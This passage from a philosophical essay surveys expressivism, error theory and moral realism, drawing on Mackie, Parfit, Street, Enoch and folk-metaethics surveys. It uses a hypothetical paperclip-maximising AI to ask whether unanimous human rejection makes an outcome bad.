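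One proposal distinguishes ordinary truth from a more substantial kind, such as correspondence with reality, and defines realism by the substantial kind. Akhlaghi objects that many minimalist expressivists find talk of substantial truth unintelligible, so they can't use it to say how their view differs from realism. He concludes that no way of distinguishing the two views is acceptable to both a realist who rejects minimalism and an expressivist who accepts it. There may still be a difference, since one side may be wrong about what is intelligible.

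Dreier's own proposal is to distinguish realists from expressivists by how they explain what it is to *think* that the paperclip universe is bad. A realist's explanation mentions badness, because for the realist, to think this is to take the universe to have that property. An expressivist says only that the person is against the outcome, or plans to be, and needs no moral facts to explain what she is thinking. Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, calls this proposal almost correct. One problem is that error theorists don't believe in moral facts either, yet they aren't expressivists.

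Gibbard makes a similar distinction. He writes that nearly everything non-naturalists say is right when properly understood, but that they leave too much unexplained. He explains what it is to believe that one must do something by describing how planning works, which he thinks is easier to understand than a non-natural property. He concedes that a non-naturalist could copy this description of the believer's state of mind, and that the two explanations might then be "two ways of saying the same thing". But the non-naturalist would still have to say what the belief is about, and Gibbard doubts that anyone has given an intelligible account of a property that requires action by its nature.

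Lewis thought quasi-realism was a kind of moral fictionalism, in which people pretend to be realists without believing in moral facts. In a passage that Wolfgang Schwarz quotes, Lewis reasons that someone who wants to say what realists say without being a realist must be make-believedly a realist. Schwarz points out that, on a quick reading, this assumes that a person must either believe in a mind-independent moral fact or pretend to. Someone who opposes the paperclips isn't pretending. The charge of pretence has more force against someone who calls the badness a "fact" to reassure an audience that wants the word to mean more than minimalism allows.

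### What agreement is still for

Expressivists who deny that agreement makes the outcome bad can still have good reasons to seek agreement. Blackburn thinks shared revulsion at atrocities matters because it is our best defence against future ones. Gibbard suggests that humans evolved to govern their feelings partly through discussion. If I keep complaining about the cake, the rest of you may correct me, and we can live together more easily when we agree about what to resent.

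According to Lenman, Gibbard borrows from Scanlon the idea that the point of morality is to live together on terms that none of us could reasonably reject. He then argues that we need more than an agreement to leave one another alone, because if each of us acts on a separate ranking of outcomes, we can end up with one that we all rank below another we could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when everyone rejects the paperclips.

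Suppose two groups each want to shape the future in their own way, and each can be careful or can hurry. Each scores its own future at 10, the other group's at 4 and the paperclips at 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of getting its way. A group that hurries alone has an 80% chance of getting its way, with a 10% chance for its rival and a 10% chance of paperclips. If both hurry, each has a 40% chance and the risk of paperclips is 20%. A group can then expect these scores:

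| | The other group is careful | The other group hurries |
|---|---|---|
| This group is careful | 7 | 4.2 |
| This group hurries | 8.4 | 5.6 |

Whatever the other group does, hurrying gives the higher score. So both groups hurry and expect 5.6, although both could have expected 7. They agree that the paperclips are the worst outcome, but they run a one-in-five risk of it. They lack a shared plan that each can rely on the other to follow.

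Gibbard concludes that an ideal agreement would give everyone a common scale of goals that weights each person's concerns equally. Lenman finds this hard to accept. He imagines two men, Troilus and Diomedes, who both want to marry the same woman. A demon could construct a prisoner's dilemma for them too, but it doesn't follow that they should give up their separate hopes and pursue a joint romantic goal. It seems enough that they compete fairly, without kidnapping her or killing each other.

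Lenman's more modest kind of agreement would also be enough for the two groups. They could keep wanting different futures and agree only on a rule against hurrying and some way to enforce it. The rule would be worth having even if only some of them cared about the paperclips for their own sake, because it would give both groups a better chance of getting what they want.

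## Error theory: why the outcome might be unwanted but not bad

The two groups could agree on a rule against hurrying without calling the paperclips bad, because both would rather avoid paperclips. An error theorist could help draft the rule and want it enforced. But error theorists hold that it is never true to call something bad, in the ordinary moral sense of the word, however many people hate it.

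### Mackie's argument

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave this view its best-known defence in 1977. He writes that most people who make moral judgments implicitly claim to be pointing to "something objectively prescriptive" (quoted in LibreTexts' *Cognitivist and Anti Realist Theory One (Moral Error Theory)*). An objectively prescriptive fact would determine what people should do, regardless of what they want or what anyone has commanded. Mackie claims that there are no such facts.

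Calling an outcome bad doesn't obviously imply that anyone should do anything, but the idea is presumably that if the paperclip universe is bad, full stop, then anyone who could prevent it has a reason to, including Clippy. If no fact gives Clippy such a reason, "the paperclip universe is bad" is untrue. "Everyone rejects the paperclip universe" can still be true, because it only describes people's attitudes.

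Suppose everyone in a village fears a woman because they believe she is a witch. She isn't one, because nobody has magical powers, and the villagers can't give her any by agreeing that she has them. An error theorist thinks the grounding premise makes the same mistake as saying that the villagers' fear turns her into a witch.

Error theorists deny that the paperclip universe would be bad, but they also deny that it would be good, acceptable, or exactly as good as a flourishing future. They think outcomes have no value to compare, just as seven is neither heavier than five nor the same weight, because numbers have no weight.

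Mackie has two main arguments that there are no objective prescriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that one of them, the argument from relativity, starts from how much moral views vary and how hard moral disagreements are to settle. Mackie thinks people's views reflect the ways of life they take part in, and that this explains the variation better than the idea that some cultures have poorer access to the moral facts. His example is two cultures that disagree about monogamy. This argument has little direct bearing on the paperclips, because people hardly disagree about them.

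Mackie's other argument, from queerness, is that objective prescriptions would be unlike anything else we know of. Someone can learn what a paperclip weighs and remain indifferent to it. But if Clippy learned that its favourite outcome was objectively bad, it would have a reason to stop pursuing it, even though its desires hadn't changed. Mackie finds it hard to see what kind of fact could give it such a reason.

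The error theorists Richard Joyce (2001) and Jonas Olson (2014) state the problem in terms of reasons. Joyce argues that moral claims imply reasons that apply to people regardless of their desires. Morality is supposed to have an authority that etiquette lacks, and Joyce thinks nothing has that authority.

Olson considers several versions of the queerness argument and relies on the one about reasons. He accepts reasons that we can explain by someone's desires or by the rules of some activity. A chess player has such a reason to protect her king, and nearly everyone has one to prevent the paperclips, given what they care about. Olson objects to facts that count in favour of an action without any such explanation.

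Critics reply that this argument seems to undermine itself, because if nothing counts in favour of anything in that way, then nothing counts in favour of believing error theory. Olson accepts that there are no irreducible reasons for belief either. But a theory can be true even if nobody has that kind of reason to believe it, and people who want true beliefs can still care whether an argument is sound. This reply seems consistent, but many people will be less willing to give up reasons for belief than reasons for action, and may therefore reject the error theorist's argument.

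### Do ordinary speakers mean anything so strong?

If people who call the paperclips bad only mean that the outcome violates their own standards, they aren't making the mistake Mackie attributes to them. Philosophers long judged what people mean from introspection or impressions of their students, as Pölzler and Wright complain in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (2019). Psychologists have since tested what people mean.

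Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about ethics, science, social conventions and taste. One ethical statement was that robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement and marked it as true, false or an opinion. The researchers then told them that someone else had disagreed with them about some of these statements, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or possibly neither of them was mistaken.

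A participant who marked a statement true or false and called the other person mistaken scored 3 for objectivism. One who called the statement an opinion and said nobody had to be mistaken scored 1, and mixed answers scored 2. A second experiment, with 76 people, replaced the question about truth with one about whether there could be a correct answer.

| Kind of statement | First experiment | Second experiment |
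|---|---|---|
| Scientific or other fact | 2.91 | 2.70 |
| Ethics | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Social convention | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Taste | 1.34 | 1.43 |

Half of the responses about ethics got the top score in the first experiment, and 70% did in the second. These averages seem to support Mackie, but scores differed greatly between issues. In the first experiment, 61% of participants called the statement about bank robbery true. Only 2% called a statement permitting abortion true, although participants on average mildly agreed with it.

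Calling a statement true is also weak evidence that someone is a moral realist. More participants called two statements about traffic rules true (86% and 80%) than one condemning gunfire on a crowded street (68%), even though people know that traffic rules depend on convention.

Perceived agreement also affects the answers. In the 2008 experiments, people who thought that "every good person on earth" held their ethical beliefs tended to treat them as more objective. Goodwin and Darley later found, in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* (2012), that people see a moral belief as more objective when they think more people share it, and that beliefs about bad acts seem more objective than beliefs about good ones. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found in experiments that people inferred from a consensus that a moral claim was universally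 true.

The judgment that the paperclips are bad is negative and very widely shared, so if these findings carry over from acts to outcomes, most people will hear it as an objective claim. That is awkward for defenders of the argument from unanimity. They hold that agreement makes realism unnecessary, but the same agreement would lead listeners to take them for realists.

### The evidence for folk anti-realism

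Pölzler and Wright (2019) argue in *Anti-Realist Pluralism* that earlier studies counted too many answers as realist. If two people from the same culture disagree about a moral question, a cultural relativist will also say that only one of them is right, the one who agrees with the culture. Subjectivists, too, think that moral claims can be true.

They recruited 172 people online and at an American college, and excluded 55 who failed attention checks, rushed, or did things like copying their explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 first learned the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality. They then answered general questions, such as whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions or illusions. They also interpreted disagreements about particular claims, such as whether men who violently punish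 their children are cruel. Those who said only one side was right then got a version in which the two sides came from different cultures.

| Where the answers put morality | General questions | Particular claims |
|---|---|---|
| Truth depends on the culture | 36% | 24% |
| Truth depends on the individual | 25% | 42% |
| Moral claims only express attitudes | 19% | 20% |
| Moral claims try to state facts, but there are none | 4% | 9% |
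| Truth is objective | 13% | 8% |
| Truth depends on God | 10% | 4% |

The published percentages add up to more than 100. Counting the last two rows as realist, Pölzler and Wright found that 77% of answers to the general questions and 89% of answers about particular claims were anti-realist. Classifying every "only one is right" answer as realist would have raised the realist share for particular claims from 11% to 40%. Much of the contrast with Goodwin and Darley therefore comes from how the researchers classified the same kind of answer.

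The study has limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. Participants could choose from four kinds of anti-realist answer but only two kinds of realist answer, so careless choices could have inflated the anti-realist total. None of the claims concerned murder or rape. The survey also took 45 minutes on average, so the sample was unusually patient.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, propose that people are objectivists about harmful actions they see as unjust. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, point out that all such research assumes participants understand the questions as the researchers intended. *Signaling (in)tolerance* found that people also change their answers when asked to give the answer that would most impress someone who agrees or disagrees with them.

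An error theorist can reply that questionnaires measure the wrong thing. Mackie's theory is about what people *implicitly* claim, and somebody can tick "it depends on the individual" and then argue about torture as though the other side had missed something. Realists say much the same when surveys go against them. David Brink, for example, says that his appeal to common sense isn't a prediction about a Gallup poll. Pölzler and Wright answer that nobody has shown that people's unreflective views are more realist, and that the first attempts to measure those views suggest otherwise. It seems fair to ask Mackie for such evidence too, because his whole argument depends on people making the implicit claim.

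Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment that comes close to the case of Clippy. They asked people about moral disagreements with characters from other cultures, including, according to Pölzler and Wright's review, aliens obsessed with pentagons. The more a character's way of life differed from the participants' own, the less participants insisted that one side had to be wrong. Many people may therefore call the paperclips bad without thinking or implying that Clippy is mistaken about anything. In that case they don't commit Mackie's error when they talk about paperclips, though they may still commit it when they disagree with people who live as they do.

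But in their last study, Ayars and Nichols found that people who reject universal moral truth tend towards a moderate relativism that treats highly unusual positions as mistaken. The cultural answers in Pölzler and Wright's study are similar, since they make moral truth depend on what most people in a culture think. This is fairly close to the grounding premise, except that it requires only a majority.

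Perhaps "bad" has more than one ordinary meaning. *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* (van Gorkum, 2020) defends the view that ordinary moral talk contains several concepts of morality, replying to the objection that people would then constantly talk past one another. If that view is right, Mackie's charge holds only for some speakers on some occasions. Some claims that something is bad would then be true, but a person who meant "bad, full stop" when speaking of the paperclips would still be in error.

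### What to do with a word that fails

An error theorist still has to decide whether to keep using moral words. Abolitionists such as Richard Garner would drop them. They think moral language makes conflicts worse, because each side claims an authority it doesn't have and becomes less willing to compromise. An abolitionist would say that we would all hate the paperclip universe and describe what it lacks, without calling it bad. Not much would be lost by dropping the word in this case, since nearly everyone agrees about it.

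Joyce would keep moral talk as a useful fiction. He compares it to an exercise rule. Someone who tells himself that he *must* do fifty sit-ups every day will probably do more than someone who admits that forty-nine would be just as good. Thinking of fifty as required keeps him from bargaining with himself, even though he doesn't believe it is. A moral fiction could similarly help people facing temptation by making some options seem out of the question.

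A member of one of the two groups might well be tempted to hurry, even though hardly anyone wants the paperclips, because each extra risk is small and the reward is large. She might resist more firmly if she thinks of the paperclips as an evil that nobody may risk than if she thinks of them as an outcome she scores at zero. However, she knows that the evil is a fiction, and may remember this when hurrying looks most attractive.

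Olson thinks it would be easier and safer to go on believing moral claims. People can believe in everyday life what they reject when they think critically about it. A man may know that his charming brother-in-law never repays money and still believe him over dinner. Similarly, an error theorist could sincerely believe, outside the seminar room, that the paperclip universe would be bad. Real beliefs motivate people more reliably than a known fiction does. But the error theorist would then hold contradictory beliefs, which is a serious drawback for anyone who values a coherent picture of the world.

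A fourth proposal is to keep the word "bad" and change its meaning. "Atom" once meant something that can't be divided, but physicists kept the word after they split the atom because what they had been studying was close enough to what the word meant. We could likewise let "bad" mean "rejected by everyone in the group", or use it, as Lewis would, for whatever imperfectly deserves the name. An error theorist can accept the first definition, which is the thinnest reading of "bad".

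Joyce doubts that moral words can survive such a change. He compares them with the Polynesian word *tapu*. European visitors learned to use it for forbidden things, but it implies a kind of contagious pollution that they didn't believe in. They concluded that nothing was really *tapu*, rather than redefining the word to mean whatever the islanders avoided. Whether "bad" is more like "atom" or *tapu* depends on how central the claim of objective authority is to its meaning, and the survey results don't make this clear.

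Much of the disagreement between an error theorist and a defender of the argument from unanimity is about words. Both can accept that everyone would reject the paperclips, that this explains our efforts to prevent them, and that Clippy has overlooked no fact. They disagree about whether "bad" is a suitable label for such an outcome. Linguists and psychologists could help find out what the word means now, and what it should mean is a practical question.

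Redefining "bad" can't give Clippy a reason to stop. If we redefined "witch" as "woman whom the whole village fears", the woman in the example would be a witch, but she still couldn't cast a spell. The new definition would also be dangerous, because people who heard the word would probably go on drawing the old conclusions. Someone who defines "bad" as "rejected by all" and then says that Clippy ought to accept our verdict is likewise drawing an old conclusion from a new definition. However we define "bad", error theorists and realists will still disagree about whether any outcome gives reasons to agents who don't care about it.

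### If there are no moral facts, does anything matter?

*The AGI Optimist's Dilemma* concludes that if there are no moral facts, the choice between flourishing humans and metal paperclips is "ultimately deeply unimportant". Error theory supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. If there are no objective facts about importance, then nothing is objectively important, but nothing is objectively *unimportant* either, in any sense that gives us a reason not to care. The post treats having no objective worth as if it were the same as having an objective worth of zero.

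The philosopher R. M. Hare told a story about a Swiss student who stayed with his family, read a novel by Albert Camus and announced in despair that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for. They agreed that people use it to express concern, and Hare then asked whose concern was missing. The student plainly cared about many things, or he wouldn't have been so upset. He was distressed because he thought mattering was something that objects do, as kettles boil, and he couldn't observe any object doing it.

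The claim that nothing matters objectively is about what the world contains besides people's attitudes. It doesn't imply that nothing matters to anyone, which is a claim about those attitudes and is obviously false. An error theorist also accepts the stronger claim that no outcome is bad. Even from that, it doesn't follow that a mother should stop wanting her children to have a future, since her desire didn't come from discovering an objective prescription.

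Hare went further and argued that it would make no difference whether objective values existed, as long as people kept caring about the same things. Mackie disagreed, arguing that if something in the world validated certain concerns, people could acquire those concerns just by finding out how things are. In the paperclip case, that would matter most for someone who doesn't already care. A realist can hope that an indifferent person, or even Clippy, will learn that the outcome is bad, while an error theorist can only hope to change what they want.

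Mackie seems right that something is lost, and some people feel the loss keenly. A person who has devoted her life to helping others because she believed that morality objectively required it may care less if she comes to think that it doesn't. This effect is psychological, and finding out how common it is would take research. Pölzler and Wright describe experiments in which people primed to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat and more likely to give to charity than people primed with subjectivism. They also note that it is unclear how well such studies replicate. If the effect is real, it would be a reason to teach error theory carefully, but it wouldn't be evidence that the theory is false.

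### The realist's wager

Someone unsure whether error theory is true might want to decide how to act without settling the question. *The risk of incorrectly believing in moral realism* criticises a common argument that such a person should act as if moral realism were true, even if they think it very unlikely. According to this argument, if realism is true and you act as if it were false, you make a real mistake, but if it is false and you act as if it were true, you lose nothing, because nothing is good or bad anyway.

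Suppose you give moral realism a 10% chance of being true, and obeying the moral facts would be worth 100 if there are any and nothing if there are none. The expected value of obeying is then 0.1 × 100 = 10. Ignoring them is worth nothing either way, so obeying is better, and it would still be better if the chance were one in a million.

The wager works only if nothing is at stake when realism is false, and *The risk of incorrectly believing in moral realism* objects that this leaves out subjectivism. On that view, what you do can still be good or bad by your own standards. Suppose that instead of obeying the alleged moral facts, you could do something worth 50 to you if realism is false. With a 0.9 probability that realism is false, that option is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45 on average, compared with 10 for obeying. An error theorist can make the same point without calling anything good, since the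 50 only has to represent how much you care.

As with the numbers we gave Clippy, nobody knows how to compare an objective value of 100 with a personal concern of 50. If the objective stakes were above 450, obeying would again be the better choice, and a believer in the wager can always claim that they are enormous. But then the argument depends on a made-up exchange rate, and any unlikely theory with large enough stakes could determine how a person lives.

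The post also describes a practical drawback of realism. A realist may spend years trying to prove her values to people who will never accept them, when she could have traded with them. The post applies this to AI developers, who might violate nearly everyone's idea of goodness in pursuit of an objective goodness that doesn't exist. One commenter replies that realists can trade too, since someone can believe in moral facts without thinking that others can be persuaded of them. Another adds that anti-realists can still argue with people about what they would want on reflection. Both replies seem right, so this drawback depends more on a person's temperament than on metaethics.

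A more basic difficulty is that "act as if realism were true" gives no practical guidance, because realism leaves open what the moral facts are. The wager supports preventing the paperclips if those facts require a flourishing future, but it might support an empty universe if they require the least possible suffering. Most people who make the wager assume that the moral facts roughly match what they already care about, in which case their existing concerns would have led them to the same actions anyway.

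In the paperclip case, the wager adds very little, because people who reject the outcome already want to prevent it, however likely they think realism is. The wager could only influence someone who doesn't care what happens to humanity but does care about obeying moral facts, if there are any. Clippy cares about neither, so it could be 99% confident in realism and still make paperclips.

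## Realism: agreement as evidence, and authority over those who disagree

Realists can easily call the paperclip universe bad. They think it would be bad even if nobody minded it, so for them unanimous rejection is at most evidence that it is bad. They support this view with cases in which something seems good or bad regardless of what anyone prefers.

### Moore's two worlds

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore replies that he does think so. He asks us to imagine a world full of mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, arranged so that nothing jars, and another that is a single heap of filth without one redeeming feature. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore can't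 help thinking that it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. He adds that we would have a duty to produce that world if no greater good were attainable.

Moore grants that the beautiful world would be even better with people in it to enjoy it, and that in any real choice some effects on conscious beings should come before mere beauty. But he argues that if beauty has some value when nobody can see it, it also adds to the value of a world where people can.

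Someone who shares Moore's judgment can say that the paperclip universe is worse than a lifeless universe that has kept its oceans and stars, even though paperclips aren't filth and a large enough expanse of identical steel might have some austere beauty. Theories that give every universe without lives a score of zero rank the two equally.

An anti-realist will point out that Moore tells us to fill one world with "whatever on this earth you most admire" and the other with everything "most disgusting to us, for whatever reason". He removes every human being from the worlds, but the reader comparing them is still human. Clippy, following the same instructions, would fill the first world with paperclips and think it better that this world exist.

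A realist can answer that we may need our feelings to detect value even if they don't create it. A geologist likewise uses her eyes to tell granite from chalk, but the difference between the rocks doesn't depend on anyone's eyes. This is a fair answer, so the anti-realist hasn't refuted Moore. But an expressivist can agree with everything Moore says about the two worlds, because people can favour a beautiful world that nobody will ever see. Moore aimed his case at Sidgwick, who thought that nothing is good unless it is related to some consciousness. The case bears on whether good things have to involve minds, but it doesn't settle whether their goodness depends on the judge's attitudes.

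Moore later wavered about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he conceded in 1942 that C. L. Stevenson's view, on which moral judgments express feelings, had as good a claim to be true as his own. He soon returned to his old position and said he couldn't imagine what had induced him to consider abandoning it. A person can waver about this without doubting which of the two worlds is better.

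### The last man

A later case involves someone with the opposite preference. In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) argued that ethics should recognise intrinsic value in nonhuman things, including some that can't feel. In The Ethics Centre's retelling of his best-known example, the last person on Earth knows humanity will end with him and spends his remaining time painlessly killing every animal, plant and microbe he can find. Most people feel he is doing something wrong, although no human will ever be worse off for it.

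The last man case is awkward for anyone who relies on unanimity, because he is the whole of humanity. If only living humans count, everyone who counts prefers the dead planet, so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. Adding more people doesn't solve the problem. If the last thousand people all voted to burn the remaining forests for fun, most of us would still think that something bad had happened.

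A defender of the argument from unanimity could expand the group to include animals, most of which would presumably rather not die, or earlier generations, most of whom would have wanted the forests to survive. But for many people the example still works if the last man destroys only plants.

The example is less clearly about outcomes. We may be reacting to the man's spite or arrogance, which would be just as ugly if he tried to destroy the forests and failed. If lightning burned the last forest after he died, nobody would have acted wrongly, and we could ask whether the result was bad in itself. That case is closer to the paperclip universe, and opinions about it are probably more divided. In *The Last Man*, Lamb examines the logic of the example closely, partly to determine what it does not show.

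The defender could define "bad" as "contrary to what humans prefer", so that the last man does nothing bad. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, object that definitions like this are substantive claims rather than mere abbreviations, so other people are free to reject them. People already understand words such as "moral" and "value", and ordinary usage doesn't restrict them to human concerns.

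That is a good objection to the definition, but an anti-realist doesn't need the definition. The last man is alone in the story, but readers who care about forests can oppose what he does based on their present attitudes, just as they can oppose a future in which everyone has come to love paperclips. To remove the influence of such attitudes, we would have to put the case to someone who had none, and that person would presumably have no opinion about it.

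### Parfit on agony

Derek Parfit's argument about agony doesn't depend on imagining an empty world. It concerns a man who knows that an event tomorrow will put him in agony. He fully understands what it will be like and has thought about it as carefully as anyone could, but he has no desire to avoid it. The agony also won't interfere with anything else he wants. If all reasons come from people's desires, he has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought the man plainly did have a reason, and concluded that some reasons don't come from desires.

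An anti-realist can reply that agony already involves an attitude, because a sensation that nobody minded wouldn't be agony. Parfit accepted that disliking a sensation helps to make it painful, but argued that the man has a reason to avoid the agony whether or not he *now* wants to avoid it. The anti-realist could then say that the reason comes from the dislike he will feel tomorrow, but would have to explain why that dislike gives him a reason if he doesn't care about it today. If the answer is that it does so whatever he thinks, the anti-realist is relying on a stance-independent principle.

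The anti-realist can also repeat the reply that we bring our own attitudes to the case. We all dread agony, so we can hardly imagine this man without feeling that he is making a terrible mistake. This reply seems less satisfying here than it did for Moore's worlds, because many people who don't much mind whether an unseen planet is beautiful find it incredible that the man has no reason to avoid the pain.

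A universe of paperclips contains no agony, so if agony were the only thing that gave everyone reasons, that universe would be better than ours. To call it bad, the realist needs a further claim, perhaps that the joy people could have gives everyone a reason to create them. Far fewer people find that obvious. So Parfit's case, though the most convincing of the three, has the least to do with paperclips. Moore's applies to them directly but is much easier to resist.

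Parfit's argument would still matter for the wider dispute, because if even one reason applies to people regardless of what they want, Mackie and Olson are wrong to reject all such reasons. Realists and their opponents would then have to argue about which other reasons there are, and they could at least conclude that the paperclips are bad.

### When agreement is evidence

The realist might try to fill the gap by arguing that if there are moral facts, and nearly everyone who considers the paperclips thinks they are bad, then this agreement is good evidence that they are.

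How strongly agreement supports the claim that an outcome is bad depends on how people came to agree. Suppose ten people each judge correctly whether an outcome is bad 60% of the time, and make up their minds independently. They are then (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely to all call an outcome bad if it is bad as if it isn't. If nine of them copied the tenth, the figure falls to 1.5. If all ten would have called it bad whatever the facts were, the figure is 1, and their agreement is no evidence, no matter how many more people like them are asked.

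When people agree for opposite reasons, as the kind person and the sadist do, their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they aren't reporting the same thing.

A realist doesn't have to expect people to agree about everything. In *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023), four people enter a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, the professor sees that someone has disturbed his papers, a botanist spots rare orchids, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. Their expertise leads them to notice different things, but everything they notice is really there. Kirwin proposes that people's differing abilities to see value work the same way. One person is good at hearing what is valuable in classical music, for instance, and another is more easily moved by the blues.

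Kirwin aims to show that realism is compatible with such differences, and she says she has no independent argument for realism. But her example suggests that agreement would count most when the people who agree have different backgrounds. If the janitor, the professor, the botanist and the detective all saw a desk, we could be confident that there was one, because they would have no common reason to imagine it. People who agree about the paperclips share a background, since they all have lives and projects that the paperclips would replace.

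Anyone who treats agreement as evidence for realism must also treat disagreement as evidence against it. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examines several arguments from disagreement against realism. He thinks that some clearly fail, and that others raise a challenge which we have no reason to think realists can't meet. Agreement could still be stronger evidence than disagreement if moral questions are so hard that people would disagree about most of them even if realism were true. Disagreement would then show little, and an unexpected agreement could show more. But we would expect people to agree in not wanting a machine to destroy everything they care about.

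### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection could have made people agree whatever the moral facts are. Street (2006) begins *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* by claiming that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. She then asks realists how this influence relates to the independent truths they believe in.

If realists say that natural selection shaped our attitudes with no relation to the truth about value, then our attitudes could match that truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. People who cared about their children fed and protected them, so more of those children survived. That explains why we care about our children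 whether or not there is any independent fact that we should.

Natural selection explains our aversion to extinction more easily than almost any other attitude. None of our ancestors had to decide whether humanity should end, but those who wanted to live, and wanted their children to live, tended to pass these desires on. The paperclip universe frustrates both desires. Intelligent creatures that evolved from something like bees might disagree with us about family, property and murder, but they too would be descended from animals that kept their young alive, so they would probably also hate the paperclips. Even agreement across the galaxy might therefore be very weak evidence for independent moral facts.

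By the same reasoning, the views of the few people who think extinction would be good could be more informative than everyone else's, since evolution gives us less reason to expect them. But we would also expect evolution to produce a horror of pain, so negative utilitarians aren't neutral either.

Street argues that anti-realists don't face this problem. If value depends on our attitudes, then whatever shaped the attitudes also shaped the truths about value, so it takes no luck for the two to match. This helps the argument from unanimity, because its defenders can accept that natural selection explains why everyone rejects the paperclips. The dilemma shows that realists need to explain how we could know independent moral facts, but it doesn't show that realism is false.

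Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had, whether our basic evaluative beliefs are true or false. Skarsaune's example is the belief that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad. If it is true, evolution led us roughly to the truth by making us value pleasure and avoid pain, even though the truth played no part in this. If it is false, evolution led us away from the truth, and realists should simply accept that we were wrong.

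We could say the same about the belief that flourishing lives are good. If they are, our evolved attachment to our descendants leads us roughly to the truth. But Clippy can use this reasoning too. If paperclips are good, the programmers who gave Clippy its goal happened to lead it to the truth.

A realist can answer that we have to trust something before we can check anything, as we trust our eyes when we read the results of an eye test. That seems a reasonable defence of someone already confident that the paperclips are bad. But her confidence then comes from how bad the outcome seems when she thinks about it. Other people's agreement adds very little support, because it comes from sharing her evolved outlook.

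### Tossing a coin for the universe

Another argument for realism depends on how we should treat people who disagree with us. Suppose you and a friend are spending the afternoon together. You want to play tennis, and your friend wants to see a film. If the conflict is only about what each of you wants, neither of you should insist. You could take turns, or toss a coin. Enoch generalises this into a principle he calls Impartiality. When a conflict is only about people's preferences or feelings, each of them should step back from their own and accept a solution that treats everybody equally.

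Now suppose your friend would rather spend the afternoon torturing a dog. You don't have to settle that by tossing a coin. In *How Objectivity Matters*, Enoch argues that theories without objective moral truths, including expressivism, have trouble explaining why you don't. If moral conflicts were just conflicts of preference, Impartiality would apply to them, and it would be as wrong to insist on sparing the dog as to insist on tennis. Since that is absurd, he rejects those theories.

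If we and Clippy only differ in what we want, perhaps we ought to toss a coin for the universe, or let Clippy have half of it. A realist who thinks the paperclips are bad regardless of what anyone wants can reject both options.

Manne and Sobel (2014), in *Disagreeing about how to disagree*, ask how disagreements about facts would have to differ from conflicts of preference for this argument to be compelling, and they resist Enoch's main conclusions. The difference is certainly less tidy than the tennis example suggests. If a stranger would like to live in your house, you don't owe him a coin toss, even though your wish to keep it is only a preference. And two equally good navigators who read a chart differently disagree about a fact, but it might be wise for them to split the difference.

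A reviewer of Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* suggests a simpler explanation of why we needn't compromise about the dog. The person who objects to the torture is also speaking for the dog, which adds weight to her side. Enoch would answer that this still gives the torturer's wishes some weight, though not enough to prevail, when they deserve none. The reviewer replies that an impartial person thinks everyone matters, which doesn't require giving weight to every preference.

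Anti-realists can say something similar about moral judgments in general. Someone who judges an act right normally thinks it takes proper account of everybody's interests. She isn't putting her own wishes first when she stands by that judgment, as she would be if she insisted on playing tennis. An expressivist's opposition to cruelty can also include opposing any compromise over it. She thinks moral judgments express attitudes, but it doesn't follow that we should treat all attitudes alike.

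These replies seem to defeat Enoch's argument when the machine would kill people, since whoever opposes it speaks for all of them. If everyone has died peacefully before the machine starts, there is nobody left to speak for, and our conflict with Clippy looks more like the one about tennis.

### You, Clippy and the empty planet

Carlsmith's *Subjectivism and moral authority* describes such a conflict. You and Clippy come across an empty planet. You want to turn it into a utopia, and Clippy wants to turn it into paperclips. Neither of you will share, trade or compromise, so you fight.

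Suppose value depends on attitudes, and you and Clippy would both keep your values after ideal reflection. Defining "good" by your own values then gives you no authority over Clippy, because Clippy can do the same. Carlsmith writes that, considered impartially, your fight is no different from one between Clippy, which wants only paperclips, and Staply, which wants only staples. Each of you is trying to impose your will on the other, and the universe isn't "rooting" for either of you.

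Many people, including Carlsmith, feel that this leaves something out. He imagines coming across bored men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun. He would want to tell them to stop, and he would feel that he was speaking with an authority that didn't come from his own will. He wouldn't be telling them what he wants, what their victim wants, or what they would want if they understood better, and he wouldn't only be threatening them.

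Carlsmith contrasts counsel with command, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who takes it from Hobbes. If a man is standing on your foot, you can counsel him by telling him so and adding that, by his own standards, the world would be better if he moved, but you also have the authority to command him to get off. If Bob is refusing chemotherapy that he would be glad to have had, he may be making a terrible mistake, but it doesn't follow that anyone may order him to accept it. So proving that someone is mistaken isn't enough to give us authority over them.

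### Would true values give you authority?

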